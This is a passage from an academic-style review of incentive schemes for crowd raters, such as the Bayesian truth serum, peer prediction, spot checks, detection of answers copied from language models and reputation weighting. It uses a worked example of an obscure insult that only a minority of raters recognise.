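Another practical flaw in the original score is that a rater who predicts 0% for an answer somebody gives can receive an unlimited penalty. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train language models, avoids this by keeping predictions away from 0% and 100%.

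Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that makes honesty the best choice in any group of three or more. It works out one rater's pay with the help of two others:

1. Take the second rater's prediction of the yes share.
2. Raise it if the first rater answered yes, or lower it if the answer was no. The size of the change is the prediction itself or its distance from 100%, whichever is smaller.
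3. Treat the result, f, as a forecast of the third rater's answer. It earns 2f − f² if that answer is yes and 1 − f² if it is no.
4. Score the first rater's own prediction in the same way and add the two scores.

Suppose the first rater knows the phrase and the second doesn't, so the second predicts an 8% chance that the third will answer yes. A yes from the first rater raises this forecast to 16%, and a no lowers it to 0%. Given both raters' evidence, the chance is about 18%, so answering yes produces the better forecast. If the first rater didn't know the phrase either, the chance would be about 7%, and answering no would be slightly better.

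Scores can't be negative under this version, but the reward for honesty can be tiny. In this example, the rater who knows the phrase gains an average of 0.03 points from an honest yes, when each of the score's two parts can earn up to 1 point. The rater who doesn't know it gains 0.003 points from an honest no. If a point were worth 10 cents, a wish to avoid trouble could easily outweigh either amount.

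This version still needs a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes have another version that needs no common prior and works for as few as two people, but it requires a prediction from each person both before and after they get their evidence. That is possible when people are about to try a product, but not when they already hold an opinion. In 2013 and 2014, Radanovic and Faltings extended the guarantee for small groups to questions with more than two answers.

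According to Cvitanić and colleagues, the later schemes that make the payment work for small groups were designed to encourage honesty, not to rank people by how much they know. A developer may want both, but only the original score is known to do both without the developer knowing the raters' prior, and the proof assumes an infinite crowd.

### Paying people not to claim knowledge they lack

Weaver and Prelec tested the payment by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. Some participants also earned money for every item they said they recognised, 10 cents in the first experiment and 25 cents in the second.

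| Share of invented items that people claimed to recognise | No special incentive | Paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Truth serum and paid to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 people in university laboratories | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| 117 students online | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum nearly cancelled the effect of paying people to exaggerate. It also worked much better than a signed oath to tell the truth. In an experiment with 70 people, all paid 15 cents for each item they said they recognised, the oath group claimed to know 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth serum group. Everyone got either the oath or the truth serum, so the experiment can't show whether the oath helped at all.

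Among the online students who had only the truth serum, individual students' total scores had a correlation of 0.69 with how well they distinguished real items from invented ones. This is encouraging for using the scores to find knowledgeable raters, although each student had answered 60 questions.

Payment did little to reduce sincere mistakes. Just over half of the truth serum group still claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented language term that they had probably confused with "interjection".

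More importantly, these experiments mostly tested whether people would stop claiming knowledge they didn't have, whereas developers looking for situated expertise want people to reveal knowledge they have been hiding. Recognition of real items did not rise under the truth serum, going from 58% to 57% in the first experiment and from 58% to 54% in the second. Two of the biggest individual falls were for Vicente Fox, a former president of Mexico, and "capacitance", a real electronics term that the study counts as invented. Some people may have stopped bluffing, but others may have become reluctant to claim something they half remembered.

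### Getting people to admit things

Research on embarrassing behaviour comes closer to the developer's problem. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the truth serum in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Psychologists given the truth serum's incentive admitted to more of these practices than those without it, and the difference was larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. Nobody could check the admissions, but probably few people would confess falsely.

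Researchers can also use predictions to estimate how many people are still hiding something. In *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, a survey of PhD candidates, 31% admitted to gift authorship (crediting an author who didn't earn it). Participants predicted that only 42% of those who had done it would admit it. Dividing 31% by 42% gives an estimate that about 73% had done it. This result depends heavily on participants' guess about other people's honesty. If they had guessed 60%, the estimate would have been 52%.

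### The score, or being told that honesty pays

Most of these studies both paid people according to the score and told them that a method invented at MIT could reward the truth. The announcement alone might change people's answers, even if the score were meaningless.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The 2,032 workers in the control group reported 43% tails, and the 1,822 who were told about the truth serum scoring reported 47%.

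That improvement probably came from the announcement. The workers never saw any scores while reporting, and the theorem doesn't give an honest person a reason to report tails. Everyone knows how a fair coin behaves, so flipping tails is not evidence that other people flipped tails. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty might explain the effect. They also ran versions in which the control group earned as much on average, and found that extra pay alone did not make people more honest.

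In a similar experiment with dice, some workers could see the current score for each option. Their reports of individual rolls were slightly closer to honest than those of workers who had only been told about the scoring, but the difference was not significant.

The best evidence that the score itself matters is a small experiment by Weaver and Prelec. They gave 27 people the recognition test without explaining the payments or asking for honesty, and after each item showed them what they had earned. The participants claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the test went on, and in the last quarter they claimed significantly fewer than the earlier control group had. They had presumably learned from experience that bluffing lost them money.

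A rater on a labelling platform would find it harder to learn that honesty pays. In the recognition test, honestly saying "I don't recognise this" usually paid well for invented items. In the 30/70 example, 70 people answer honestly and lose 0.44 points each. The theorem guarantees only that honesty had the higher expected score, which they can't check from a single payment. If they see many results like this, they may reasonably conclude that the system is unfair.

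### Failed replications

The evidence has weakened since 2017. Two teams have tested the truth serum in registered reports, studies whose plans reviewers approve before anyone collects the data.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated a study in which the truth serum had changed answers to four out of seven philosophical questions. With 706 participants, they found no significant difference on any of the seven between the truth serum group and a group with no incentive. They also tested the serum's parts separately, and extra money made no significant difference compared with the control group. Asking people to predict others' answers as well as give their own changed the answers to one question, which is weak evidence that making predictions can itself affect people's own answers.

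In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people about ten statements that many would be embarrassed to support, such as that some groups are simply inferior. They expected the truth serum to increase agreement by making people more candid, but it reduced agreement, which averaged 25.0 without the serum and about 23 with it on a scale from 10 to 50. Paying half the bonus midway through, to show that the money was real, made no difference.

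All the groups made predictions, so the second question doesn't explain the result. Neville and Williams suggest that people may have given more respectable answers because they knew someone would judge their honesty. They also consider that careful, honest answers might have been less prejudiced. The first explanation would be a problem for developers, because raters who feel watched might give the answer that most people consider safe.

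Neither study is an exact test of the theorem. Both gave bonuses only to the highest scorers, as Frank and colleagues had, while the theorem assumes people want the highest average score. Someone competing for a place in the top third may do better by gambling. Both studies also asked about opinions, where it is unclear which way honesty should move the answers.

The truth serum has also had mixed results in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on donating $4 to an arts agency. 44% voted in favour when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but used the truth serum. But *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes another study in which the truth serum removed hypothetical bias for only one of the goods tested.

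### The cost of the second question

Predictions take time, and the work grows with the number of possible answers. On NVIDIA's scale, each rater would have to estimate seven percentages for every item.

Weaver and Prelec suggest asking only a small random sample of raters for predictions and using their predictions to score everyone. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that asking one rater would be enough if people shared a common prior. But in the 30/70 example, a sample of five raters would include none of the 30 about one time in six. All the predictions would then be 8%, and the information score for yes would rise from 1.05 to 1.32. The scoring would still favour yes, but the payments would depend partly on who was sampled.

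A developer who drops the predictions needs another source of information to keep the guarantee, such as the same raters' answers to many similar items. Radanovic and Faltings proved that if the developer doesn't know the raters' prior, no payment based only on their answers to a single question can make honesty an equilibrium for every possible prior.

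## Scoring raters against each other without asking for predictions

The simplest payment that needs no predictions is a fixed sum for matching another rater's answer, a scheme called output agreement. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) studies what knowledge it can elicit. In the 30/70 example, this payment gives the 30 a reason to hide what they know. One of them who says yes matches 29 of the other 99 raters, or about 29%. If she says no, she matches 70 of them, or about 71%.

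A developer can reward honesty without asking for predictions by either finding out the prior or comparing answers across many items. Both are forms of peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a rater's report against other raters' reports, without using ground truth.

### When the developer already knows the odds

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). They were thinking of online reviews, such as an eBay buyer's report of a bad experience with a highly rated seller. Their method turns the buyer's report into a forecast of another rater's report and pays her based on its accuracy.

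In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should therefore think the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, so under output agreement she would claim to be satisfied. Under the new method, an honest report produces a forecast of 54%, which earns an average score of −0.69 with a logarithmic rule. A false report produces a less accurate forecast of 71%, which lowers the average to −0.75. As with the truth serum, a flat fee can keep the payments positive.

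The same method works in the 30/70 example if the developer knows that a rater who recognises the phrase should expect 20% of others to say yes, and one who doesn't should expect 8%. One of the 30 then averages −0.50 for an honest yes and −0.57 for a false no. One of the 70 averages −0.28 for an honest no and −0.33 for a false yes.

Raters don't have to make predictions, but the developer must know how many people would recognise an insult the developer may never have heard. Miller and colleagues discuss estimating such figures from past ratings, but those ratings could be badly misleading here. For example, they might mostly concern openly insulting messages, for which 60% of other raters agree with a yes. If the developer then turns every yes into a forecast of 60% and every no into a forecast of 5%, a rater who recognises the obscure phrase would average −0.84 for an honest yes and −0.64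 for a false no, so she would be paid more for hiding what she knows.

Even with the right figures, raters can score higher by ignoring the messages. If everyone always says no, the forecast is always 92% no, and each rater scores −0.08, which is better than any rater averages by reporting honestly. Nobody gains by switching, because a lone yes would score −0.22. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which raters score well by all reporting something unrelated to what they know. Every rule that compares raters only with each other has uninformative equilibria, but a rule can be designed to give raters lower scores in them than for honest reporting.

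### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found such a rule for raters who answer several yes-or-no items. In its simplest form, it scores two raters like this:

1. Take an item that both raters answered. Each earns one point if their answers match.
2. Take the first rater's answer to a second item and the other rater's answer to a third. Each loses one point if those answers match.

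The raters don't know which items the developer will use for which step. Two raters who always say no will match both times and earn nothing, and raters who answer by coin toss also average zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. They also show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if every item has some chance, however small, of reaching a trusted rater who is honest and right more than half the time. The developer doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are.

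To see how this affects a minority, suppose that half the messages in a batch contain the insult and that 30% of raters (the insiders) recognise it. The other 70% (the outsiders) always say no. On an insulting message, a yes matches 30% of raters, but only 15% of all answers in the batch are yes, so an honest yes earns an average of 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15. A no matches 70% of raters, but 85% of all answers are no, so it earns an average of 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15. On a harmless message, everyone says no, and an honest no earns 1 − 0.85 = +0.15.

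Honest insiders therefore average +0.15 and outsiders average 0. An insider who always said no would also average 0. Under output agreement, she would match other raters 85% of the time by always saying no but only 65% of the time by answering honestly.

The Bayesian truth serum also rewards answers that are more common than expected, but it gets the expectation from raters' predictions, whereas this rule gets it from their answers to other items. The scores can also help a developer find the insiders without knowing any correct answers, but this takes many items. After 100 comparisons, chance would typically move an insider's average up or down by about 0.07, so some insiders would still look like outsiders.

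If only one message in 100 contains the phrase, an honest yes to that message earns about +0.30, twice as much as before, but an insider's average over the whole batch falls to 0.006. So she has a good reason to report an insult she notices, but hardly any reason to read 100 messages carefully to find it. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that expected payments shrink towards zero when nearly all items have the same correct answer, and suggest scaling the payments up.

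### When outsiders read the messages the wrong way round

The rule can also penalize people for knowing more than the majority. If the insult sounds like a compliment, and the harmless half of the batch consists of rough-sounding jokes between friends, outsiders will say no to every insult and yes to every joke.

An honest insider agrees with other insiders on every message and with outsiders on none, so she matches 30% of raters on the same message. Across different messages, she matches them half the time, so her average score is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. If she reversed all her answers, she would earn +0.20, the same as the outsiders, who are wrong on every message.

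Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude this case by assuming that every rater who makes an effort is right at least half the time. Outsiders barely meet that condition in the first case, where they are right about the harmless half of the messages, and fail it in the second, where they are never right. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest screening raters with a test beforehand, but outsiders could easily pass a general test and still misread this community's messages.

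*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) allows raters to differ in ability, but for yes-or-no items it requires the answers of every pair of raters to be positively correlated. In practice, these rules protect a minority only if its knowledge is not negatively correlated with the majority's reading, although a large minority can still be protected when the negative correlation is mild. With 30% insiders, honesty benefits insiders on average until outsiders say yes to harmless messages about 43 percentage points more often than to insulting ones. With 5% insiders, honesty puts them at a disadvantage once that gap is just over five points.

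### Obscure insults among obvious ones

Insiders can also have a reason to hide what they know when the outsiders' mistakes are more ordinary. Most batches contain a mixture of messages. Suppose that insiders are 30% of raters and that 40% of the messages are openly insulting, 10% contain the obscure phrase that only insiders recognise, and 50% are harmless. Everyone says yes to the open insults and no to the harmless messages, so if insiders answer honestly, about 43% of all answers are yes. An honest yes to the obscure phrase matches 30% of raters, so it scores 0.30 − 0.43 = −0.13, and a false no scores +0.13. Insiders therefore score better by saying yes only to the open insults.

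The theory doesn't account for this because it treats a rater's yes as everything she knows about the message, when she also knows whether other people are likely to notice the insult. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) studies people who observe something richer than a yes or a no and must choose a cut-off for saying yes. Payment rules that reward honesty in the simpler model support only certain cut-offs as equilibria in the richer one, and some of those equilibria are unstable. An insider who wants to be honest would say yes to both kinds of insult, but these payments may push her cut-off higher.

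The developer could avoid the problem by comparing the obscure insults only with similar messages, but to sort the messages that way, they would already need to know a lot about which ones were insulting.

### More than two answers

Simple matching also works poorly on longer scales, such as NVIDIA's seven-point scale. If one person gives an essay 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it a 2. Shnayder and colleagues point out that graders could earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2.

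They checked how common this problem is using 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other. Simple matching is safe when one rater's answer makes another rater less likely to give each of the other answers. This was true for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more.

Their solution, correlated agreement, uses a table of which answers count as agreeing. Two answers agree if pairs of raters give them to the same item more often than to different items, so a +2 might agree with a +3. The rest of the scoring is the same. They prove that no strategy scores higher than honest answering if the table is right, and that raters who ignore the items average zero.

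However, honesty isn't always strictly better than the alternatives. In a set of animal pictures, one rater's "ape" might count as agreeing with another's "ape" or "monkey", and with no other label. The same might be true of "monkey". A rater could then swap the two labels without being paid less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of agreement. This could matter for situated expertise, because the payment gives insiders no reason to distinguish two labels that the rest of the crowd uses interchangeably.

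A developer who doesn't know the correlations can estimate the table from raters' answers. Shnayder and colleagues split the items into two halves and score each half with the table from the other, so raters' answers in one half can't affect the table used to score that half. In their proof, the number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so a seven-point scale would need about 43 times as many items as a yes-or-no question.

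The estimated table doesn't help insiders when outsiders take messages to mean the opposite of what they do. The outsiders agree with each other and make up most of the crowd, so the pooled answers look positively correlated, and scoring with a single table still marks insiders as if they were wrong. Some later rules first sort raters into clusters and use different tables for different clusters.

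### Bonuses for reaching a threshold

All these proofs concern a rater's average score. The scoring methods encourage honesty if pay rises in a straight line with the score, but many employers prefer to give a bonus to anyone who passes a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty can then stop being the best choice.

Their example uses correlated agreement with only two items. A rater gets the lowest possible score, −1, if she answers the two items differently and the other rater gives the opposite answer to each. If two honest raters both say yes to an item 40% of the time, both say no 30% of the time, and disagree 15% of the time in each direction, this happens in 4.5% of cases. A rater who gives the same answer to both items can never score −1. So if the developer pays a bonus to everyone who scores above −1, a rater can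 guarantee it by giving both items the same answer without reading them, while an honest rater may miss it.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance. If the other rater is honest, an honest rater must be at least as likely to reach any given score as she would be with any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice under any payment that rises with the score.

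One way to get this property is to turn the score into the chance of winning a single prize. Raters then have the best chance of winning when they maximize their average score. But a single prize depends heavily on luck, so it hardly distinguishes careful raters from careless ones. The team measures this with sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's random variation. With 100 items, replacing output agreement with a single lottery reduces sensitivity by a factor of ten. Running a separate lottery for each small group of items recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

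Their own rule, enforced agreement, needs no lottery. For yes-or-no items, it works like this:

1. The developer decides how many yes and no answers each rater should have, such as 50 of each in a batch of 100.
2. If a rater gives too many of one answer, the developer picks enough of them at random and flips them.
3. The rater's score is the share of the resulting answers that match another rater's.

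The flips only affect pay, so the developer can still use the original answers as labels. Someone who says no to all 100 messages gains nothing from choosing the popular answer, because 50 of her answers, chosen at random, are flipped to yes.

The table shows an insider's average score under three payment rules in the two earlier cases, if the other raters answer as described. In both cases, half the messages contain the insult and 30% of raters are insiders.

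| Payment rule and outsiders' behaviour | Insider is honest | Insider always says no | Insider reverses her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, outsiders always say no | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, outsiders always say no | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Enforced agreement, outsiders always say no | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Output agreement, outsiders read messages the wrong way round | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
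| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, outsiders read messages the wrong way round | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Enforced agreement, outsiders read messages the wrong way round | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, enforced agreement protects insiders in the first case but not in the second. The proof again requires raters' answers to be positively correlated, and it covers only yes-or-no items. With more options, some ways of swapping answers can give raters a better chance of a high score than answering honestly.

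Zhang, Pennock and colleagues tested the rules in simulations based on two real datasets, yes-or-no judgments of chemical compounds and four-way judgments of tweet sentiment. For yes-or-no items, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the rules with the stronger property, unless the two answers were almost equally common. It did well even when the team required half the answers to be yes and half to be no.

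They also simulated 50 raters and 500 items and calculated how much a developer would have to pay for a given level of effort. Enforced agreement with a threshold bonus was cheaper than any of the rules with straight-line pay, and the savings were larger when the developer wanted more effort. But the simulated raters all worked out the most profitable level of effort, and real raters may not.

### What people did in an experiment

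*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled experiment on peer prediction, in which nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers were recruited for a Halloween game. In each round, a group of players visited a house that gave out M&M's and gummy bears in one of two proportions. Each player saw only the sweet they received, then told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid the players by comparing their claims.

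In the first version, three players could earn $1.50 each per round by all claiming M&M's, or $1.20 by all claiming gummy bears. Players received their average over 20 rounds. If everyone was honest, they earned an average of $0.91. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's, whatever they had received, rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone being honest.

Making the two uninformative equilibria pay the same didn't help much. In that version, 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and fewer than 4% ended with players reporting honestly. Players couldn't send each other messages, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

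People in this experiment were more honest without peer prediction. When a different group of players each received a flat $0.90 a round and played alone, two thirds of them were honest throughout.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) objects that naming a sweet takes almost no effort, and that the players saw the payments but nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium. A developer would normally ask for honesty and explain to raters why it pays. Gao, Mao and colleagues also think that peer prediction may suit tasks where honest work takes much more effort than gaming the payments. Reading messages carefully is closer to such a task than naming a sweet is, but flat pay gives raters no reason to read carefully either.

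Another reply is that the experiment used an older type of rule. Players who always claimed M&M's would average zero under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, while honest players would average about +0.13. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations of people learning from experience in which honesty was much more stable under rules that rewarded it more than any other strategy. They also cite an experiment by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative answers were not a problem, though that experiment offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

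However, two other versions of the Halloween game suggest that removing the temptation isn't enough. In one, all making the same claim was no longer an equilibrium. In the other, it was still an equilibrium but paid each player only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Both changes stopped most players from coordinating on a single answer, but no game in either version settled on honesty. More than half the players in the first of these versions seemed to choose almost at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated to work out. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also describes a 2020 attempt to test peer prediction on long-term forecasts, which did not provide convincing evidence that it works.

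### Agreeing about something easier

Raters can coordinate without always giving the same answer by basing their answers on something easy to see, such as whether the message is long. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, call this a low-quality signal. Such a signal may have nothing to do with the question.

If half the messages are long, and every rater says yes to those and no to the rest, any two raters always agree on the same message and agree half the time on different messages. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then gives everyone a score of +0.50. That is more than the +0.15 that honest insiders scored in the first case, and raters can get it without reading the messages.

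Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this is a general problem. Their result covers any payment rule that uses only raters' reports and doesn't depend on knowing how the raters' evidence is distributed. Under any such rule, there is some situation in which all the raters would be better off, counting both pay and effort, if they reported a signal that takes little effort to observe. Their reports alone aren't enough to determine which signal they are using. Earlier proofs that honest reporting earns the most assumed that raters had only one signal to report.

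Shnayder and colleagues accept this criticism, but show that correlated agreement is safe if the intended signal scores higher than any low-effort signal could. That condition is plausible when careful raters mostly agree, but much less so for situated expertise, because insiders disagree with most of the crowd and so score low when they report honestly.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend spot checks instead. A trusted evaluator judges a random sample of the items, and raters earn more for agreeing with that evaluator. They receive flat pay for the other items. Suppose the extra effort of careful work is worth 2 cents an item to a rater, and careful work earns her an average of 20 cents more than a low-effort answer when the item is checked. The developer then needs to check just over 10% of items to make honesty her best choice, whatever the other raters do.

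Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding peer prediction to the unchecked items does not let the developer check fewer of them. For every applicable rule they knew of, making honesty the most profitable equilibrium takes at least as many checks as it would with spot checks and flat pay. With flat pay, the checks only have to make effort worthwhile for one person at a time, but with peer prediction they must also outweigh what raters can earn by coordinating on the low-effort signal. The proof covers only the number of checks, not the cost of the payments, which makes sense for students earning grades but less sense for a company paying workers.

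Spot checks work well against laziness, but like OpenAI's test of agreement with its own researchers, they penalize insiders if the evaluator has never heard the phrase. Before judging the sampled messages, the evaluator could avoid this by asking raters on both sides to explain their answers.

### Answers copied from a language model

Raters can now ask a language model, which gives them a much better signal than message length for little effort. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers in language technology and related subjects, 44% of whom had noticed signs of language models in free-text answers they had crowdsourced. Of these, 93% had expected it, but half didn't know what precautions to take. They most often spotted it from a distinctive writing style or unusually fast answers. A developer who collects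 only yes-or-no ratings can't use writing style as a clue.

Raters can score higher by copying a model than by answering honestly. If all the raters in the mixed batch described earlier copy a model that recognises the openly insulting messages but misses the obscure phrase, they average +0.48 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If they all answer honestly, insiders average +0.43 and outsiders +0.46, and both do much more work. Copying also removes all evidence of what the insiders know from the answers.

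Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found a way to remove the model's contribution from raters' scores. The developer asks a model to label the items, then applies correlated agreement separately to those it labelled yes and those it labelled no. Raters earn points only by agreeing about something that the model's label doesn't already reveal. Those who copy the same model give identical answers within each group, so they match just as often on different items as on the same one, and score zero.

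This also solves the problem of obscure insults among obvious ones in the mixed batch. The model puts the openly insulting messages in one group and the obscure insults and harmless messages in another. Only 5% of the answers in the second group are yes, so an honest yes to the obscure phrase now earns 0.30 − 0.05 = +0.25 instead of −0.13.

The benefit depends on the model not knowing the phrase. If it does, it would group the obscure insults with the openly insulting messages, where 86% of answers are yes. An honest yes would then score −0.56 and a false no +0.56. The developer could get the right label from the model, but wouldn't know to trust it over the 70% of raters who said no.

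Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five widely used language models. Once the team accounted for the developer's own copy of the model's answers, human raters' answers were consistently more strongly correlated with each other than the models' answers were. This held when the raters and the developer used the same model. The team then added simulated cheaters to the data, and their method identified them in mixed crowds more reliably than the other methods they compared.

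The method is designed to catch people who, on some items, copy the model or answer at random without considering what they think. The team could not guarantee that it would catch more calculating behaviour, because two sets of answers from language models usually remained somewhat correlated even after the correction. Zhang, Pang and colleagues say that detecting raters who form their own judgment before deciding whether to cheat may require checking many answers against the truth. One such rater would be an insider who recognises the insult, sees that the model calls the message harmless and decides to say no.

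## Weighting raters by their record

Raters' past work can help a developer decide whose answers to follow. Each rater's reputation weight can be based on how often they are right on gold questions, which are test items with known answers, or on how often they agree with other people. The choice matters for situated expertise, because someone with rare knowledge can be right on nearly every gold question and still disagree with most of the crowd.

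### How much a good record should count

Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*. In 1982, Nitzan and Paroush showed that the best weight for this rater is the log-odds of being right:

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

The developer adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) explains that this rule is optimal when the developer knows every rater's accuracy and the raters make their mistakes independently.

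A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 75% of the time gets 1.10. If the 95% rater says "yes" and two 75% raters say "no", "yes" wins by 2.94 to 2.20. The evidence favours "yes" by odds of 19 to 9, so "yes" has about a 68% chance of being right if the two answers were equally likely to begin with. If a third 75% rater also said "no", the odds would become 19 to 27 and "no" would win.

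A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their yes counts as a no. As *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, a rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the developer can reverse the answers. But if the record is mistaken, the developer will reverse good answers.

Developers have to estimate accuracy from a limited number of gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that this number should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or 20 for someone who labels 400 messages. A rater whose true accuracy is 95% has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, in which case the formula would give her an infinite weight. Developers therefore need to cap the weights or pull extreme scores towards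 the average.

The gains can be modest even with plenty of gold questions. Users of a Centaur Labs app sorted images of skin lesions into seven types, and most of the images they saw had known answers, which gave each user a record. On 1,511 test images, the most popular answer was right 78.2% of the time. Weighting answers by each person's accuracy raised this to 79.6%, and logarithmic weights gave almost the same labels. Keeping only the seven best people for each image did slightly better, at 80.3%, but keeping only the single best person did badly on the rarer types. With fewer than about 20 test answers per person, weighting by accuracy did no better than an ordinary vote. Weights that also accounted for each person's pattern of mistakes needed more than 500.

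The vote already did well on these images, so weighting could improve it only slightly. Weighting can help more when a minority knows something that most raters don't, but only if the gold questions test that knowledge.

### Who writes the gold questions

In the 30/70 example, suppose everyone is right about 90% of ordinary messages. On messages containing the obscure insult, the 30 insiders are still right 90% of the time, but the 70 outsiders are right only 10% of the time. If none of the gold questions contains the insult, everyone gets the same weight and the outsiders win as before. For the insiders to win, about 23% of the gold questions would have to contain it. If one message in 100 contains the insult and a developer picks 20 gold questions at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them will contain it.

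If the person who writes the gold questions doesn't know the phrase, including it makes matters worse. They will mark the insulting messages as harmless, and the insiders will lose points for being right. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a formula for this kind of mistake. A judge who is right with probability *j* will estimate a rater's accuracy as

j · p + (1 − j) · (1 − p),

because the judge also gives credit when both of them are wrong. If the judge is right 70% of the time, a rater with 95% accuracy appears to have 68%, and her weight falls from 2.94 to 0.75. If the judge is right about only 30% of messages of this kind, she appears to have 32%. Her weight is then −0.75, and the developer counts her answers in reverse.

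Reliable answers to check raters against can be hard to get even in medicine, where right answers are clearer than they are for offensive speech. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) found that about 25% of papers relied on a single expert for their gold standard and about 37% on several. The survey warns against using one expert, since experts often disagree on all but the most trivial tasks. For toxic language, *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation* (2023) notes that assuming known answers exist can be unrealistic, and cites proposals to let communities define them.

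That would help in the 30/70 example. A few people who know the neighbourhood's speech could write the gold questions, and the developer could then find other raters who share their knowledge. This would take those few people much less time than labelling everything. But it means naming some experts in advance, which the developer had hoped to avoid.

### Credit for being right when others are wrong

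In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measure each person's contribution, which is how much better the crowd's average does with that person than without them. An ordinary accuracy score, by contrast, gives the same credit for an easy question as for one that nearly everyone else got wrong. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is zero or less and weight the rest by their contributions.

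For a yes-or-no question, the crowd's score is 100 − 100 · (1 − m)², where *m* is the average probability given to the correct answer. In the earlier version of the example with probabilities, the 30 insiders give 0.9 and the 70 outsiders give 0.2, so the average is 0.41 and the score is 65.2. Removing one insider lowers the score by 0.59, and removing one outsider raises it by 0.25. If everyone gives the same probability on the other gold questions, their contributions there are zero, so a single gold question containing the phrase is enough to leave only the insiders.

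Budescu and Chen tested this on 104 current events, using forecasts from 420 volunteers who had each predicted at least ten. The plain average scored 83.7 and the contribution method 88.3, which closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score. About 60% of the gain came from choosing whom to include and the rest from the weights. Weighting people by their own past accuracy did worse than the plain average, scoring 77.4 with all 420 and 80.1 with a smaller group of top scorers. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so their own scores are a poor guide to who improves the group's forecast.

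The method also beat the plain average on 71 of 90 later events. In a second study of professional forecasts for the European economy, it improved predictions of inflation by about 7%. It could do little to improve predictions of economic growth, because the forecasters did worse than if they had given every outcome the same probability.

This is one of the better results for finding hidden expertise, since the method rewards people for being right when the crowd is wrong. But forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas feedback data often has no outcome to check. The method is also very sensitive to mistakes in the gold questions. If the official answer to the one question containing the phrase were "harmless", each insider's contribution would be −0.40 and each outsider's +0.17, and the developer would drop every insider.

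### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Developers without gold questions often look at agreement instead. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show why this can work. If two people make their mistakes independently and are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, they agree with probability

p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q).

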